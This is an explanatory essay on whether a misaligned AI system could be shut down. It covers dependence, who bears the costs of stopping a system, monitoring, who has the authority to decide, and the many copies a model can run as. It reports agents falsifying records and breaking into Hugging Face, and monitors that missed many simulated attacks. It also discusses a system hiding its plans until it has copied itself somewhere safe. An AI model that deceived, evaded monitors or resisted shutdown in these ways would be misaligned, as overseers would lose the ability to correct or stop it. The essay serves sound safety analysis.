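A system with enough of any one of these could be very hard to stop. It may have done nothing to acquire them, because developers have commercial reasons to provide several. Customers want a fast service that they can build their business on and that doesn't fail when one computer does. Engineers design services to keep running even if somebody pulls out a power cable, and the design works equally well whether that person did it by accident or on purpose.

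*Un-unpluggability* predicts that dependence will cause trouble first, and emotional dependence perhaps as much as economic dependence. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and check prescriptions, and no longer has enough staff to do this work without it. Someone then finds signs that the system is misaligned. Switching it off would delay treatment that afternoon, while leaving it on might do no harm. The hospital could make the decision easier by practising a day without the system every few months, but it would have to pay for staff and skills it rarely used.

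Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could lose influence this way, by handing over more and more decisions, without any single decisive incident. They don't regard delegation itself as a loss of control, since people may keep the right to overrule the system and the ability to replace it. But the hospital could no longer replace the system once nobody there could do the work.

The people who bear the cost of stopping a system are often not the ones who benefit. Suppose that shutting down a company's AI service for a day would cost the company $100 million, and that leaving it on has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the cost of stopping, so the company should shut the service down. But if the company is worth $50 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss from the disaster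 is only $50 million. If it considers only its own interest, it will keep the service running.

Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares shutting down an AI to OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the power to dismiss him but took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. A reader objected that the board hadn't given people a good reason, and that a shutdown would last if there were one. That may be true when the danger is obvious, but a shutdown early enough to prevent the harm also prevents the best evidence that it was needed. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove that the cold was dangerous.

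*Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic about companies. It argues that data centres earn too much money for their owners to turn them off readily, and that companies have dismissed each warning sign so far by saying, for example, that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too artificial. OpenAI's new rule about pausing after severe alerts is some evidence against this, since it commits the company in advance. But OpenAI adopted the rule only after its agents had broken into another company.

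### Noticing in time

An off switch helps only if somebody realises it is time to use it. According to Axios, Anthropic tested the monitoring for its model Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never, which means they caught between 23% and 47% of the 400 trials. Those figures are for an older model and its monitors. The overall rate also understates the risk from some attacks, because a system that happened to find one of the 20 that were never caught could repeat it with little risk of discovery, at least until somebody improved the monitors.

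*Can we just pull the plug?* argues that a system smarter than people would hide its plans until it had copied itself somewhere safe. That is a sensible strategy for a system that is trying to avoid shutdown and understands how people would respond. The claim is hard to test because a system hiding its plans and one with nothing to hide could both show no warning signs. In the incidents of 2026, some agents falsified records, but OpenAI's engineers still had warnings and needed somebody who could interpret them.

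OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes to check a severe alert, which is quick for an office but long enough for software to do a lot. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds would take 180 steps in that time, and 700 agents, about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, would take 126,000. OpenAI therefore wants to develop "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown would avoid the delay and the awkwardness of asking a colleague to stop. But it would also turn off a useful system whenever the alarm was wrong, and the more people depended on that system, the more pressure there would be to make the alarm less sensitive.

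### Who has the authority

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND asked about 50 people, including current and former officials, to play the US president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

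In all four exercises, the players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the vulnerable systems. They did not know which systems to unplug first, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the systems. They also worried about how a shutdown would affect the economy, but could not estimate the effect.

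Even more awkwardly, the players had to decide how to treat China before they knew whether it or an AI system had launched the attack. They wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but they needed its help to close networks quickly if an AI system was. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have lost them the cooperation they needed to stop the agents.

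RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the agents had spread, so the exercises don't show that such an attack is likely. Each exercise lasted only two hours, and the players had no time to prepare, but real officials might not have much longer. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a detailed plan in place before any crisis.

The question of authority is simpler for a single company, but the person who can switch the machine off usually works for the people who would lose money if it were switched off. Second Thoughts recommends giving the decision to an independent body, probably part of a government, with clear criteria and regular rehearsals. Its model is the range safety officer at a rocket launch, who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. It is encouraging that launch sites have made this work, but a misaligned machine may be harder to recognise than a stray rocket,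 and hospitals may depend on the machine staying on.

### How many copies are running

Popular AI models have no single off switch. Second Thoughts describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer at OpenAI discovers, in late 2023, that GPT-4 has gone rogue. The engineer would have to shut down ChatGPT, several services for outside programmers, and experimental versions that perhaps nobody had listed. Microsoft also ran its own copies, so it would have to act too. If there were 50 such systems and a 1% chance of overlooking each one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 40%.

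A system that has been switched off may also come back on. In March 2016 Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, because Twitter users had taught it to write offensive messages. About a week later the company accidentally switched it on again during testing, and Tay got stuck sending the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

Stopping every copy is often unnecessary. If one agent misbehaves at a bank, a copy of the same model helping a student with an essay is not part of the problem unless the two can communicate. The bank needs to stop its own agent and cancel that agent's access. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that does this. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The operator doesn't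 have to find the agent, but the switch works only on accounts the operator controls. It would help less against agents that had obtained someone else's credentials, as the ones that attacked Hugging Face did.

Some models have no central switch because their makers let anyone download them. A system that had copied itself onto other people's computers would have no central switch either, though it would still need powerful chips to run. Vox reports that stopping such a system might require shutting down the internet, or large parts of it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines this and two other last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. The first two would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate the response. The third would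 require people to trust another AI system while one was already out of control.

In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed that AI chips should run only with a valid licence, so that people could stop a system by withholding permission instead of hunting for its copies. Trains have long had a similar device, a handle that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. Versions of the technology already exist, but the think tank thought they needed better protection against tampering. Countries would also have to agree to build it into every advanced chip. People would still have to notice that a system was dangerous before refusing to renew its licence, and until then they would renew it routinely.
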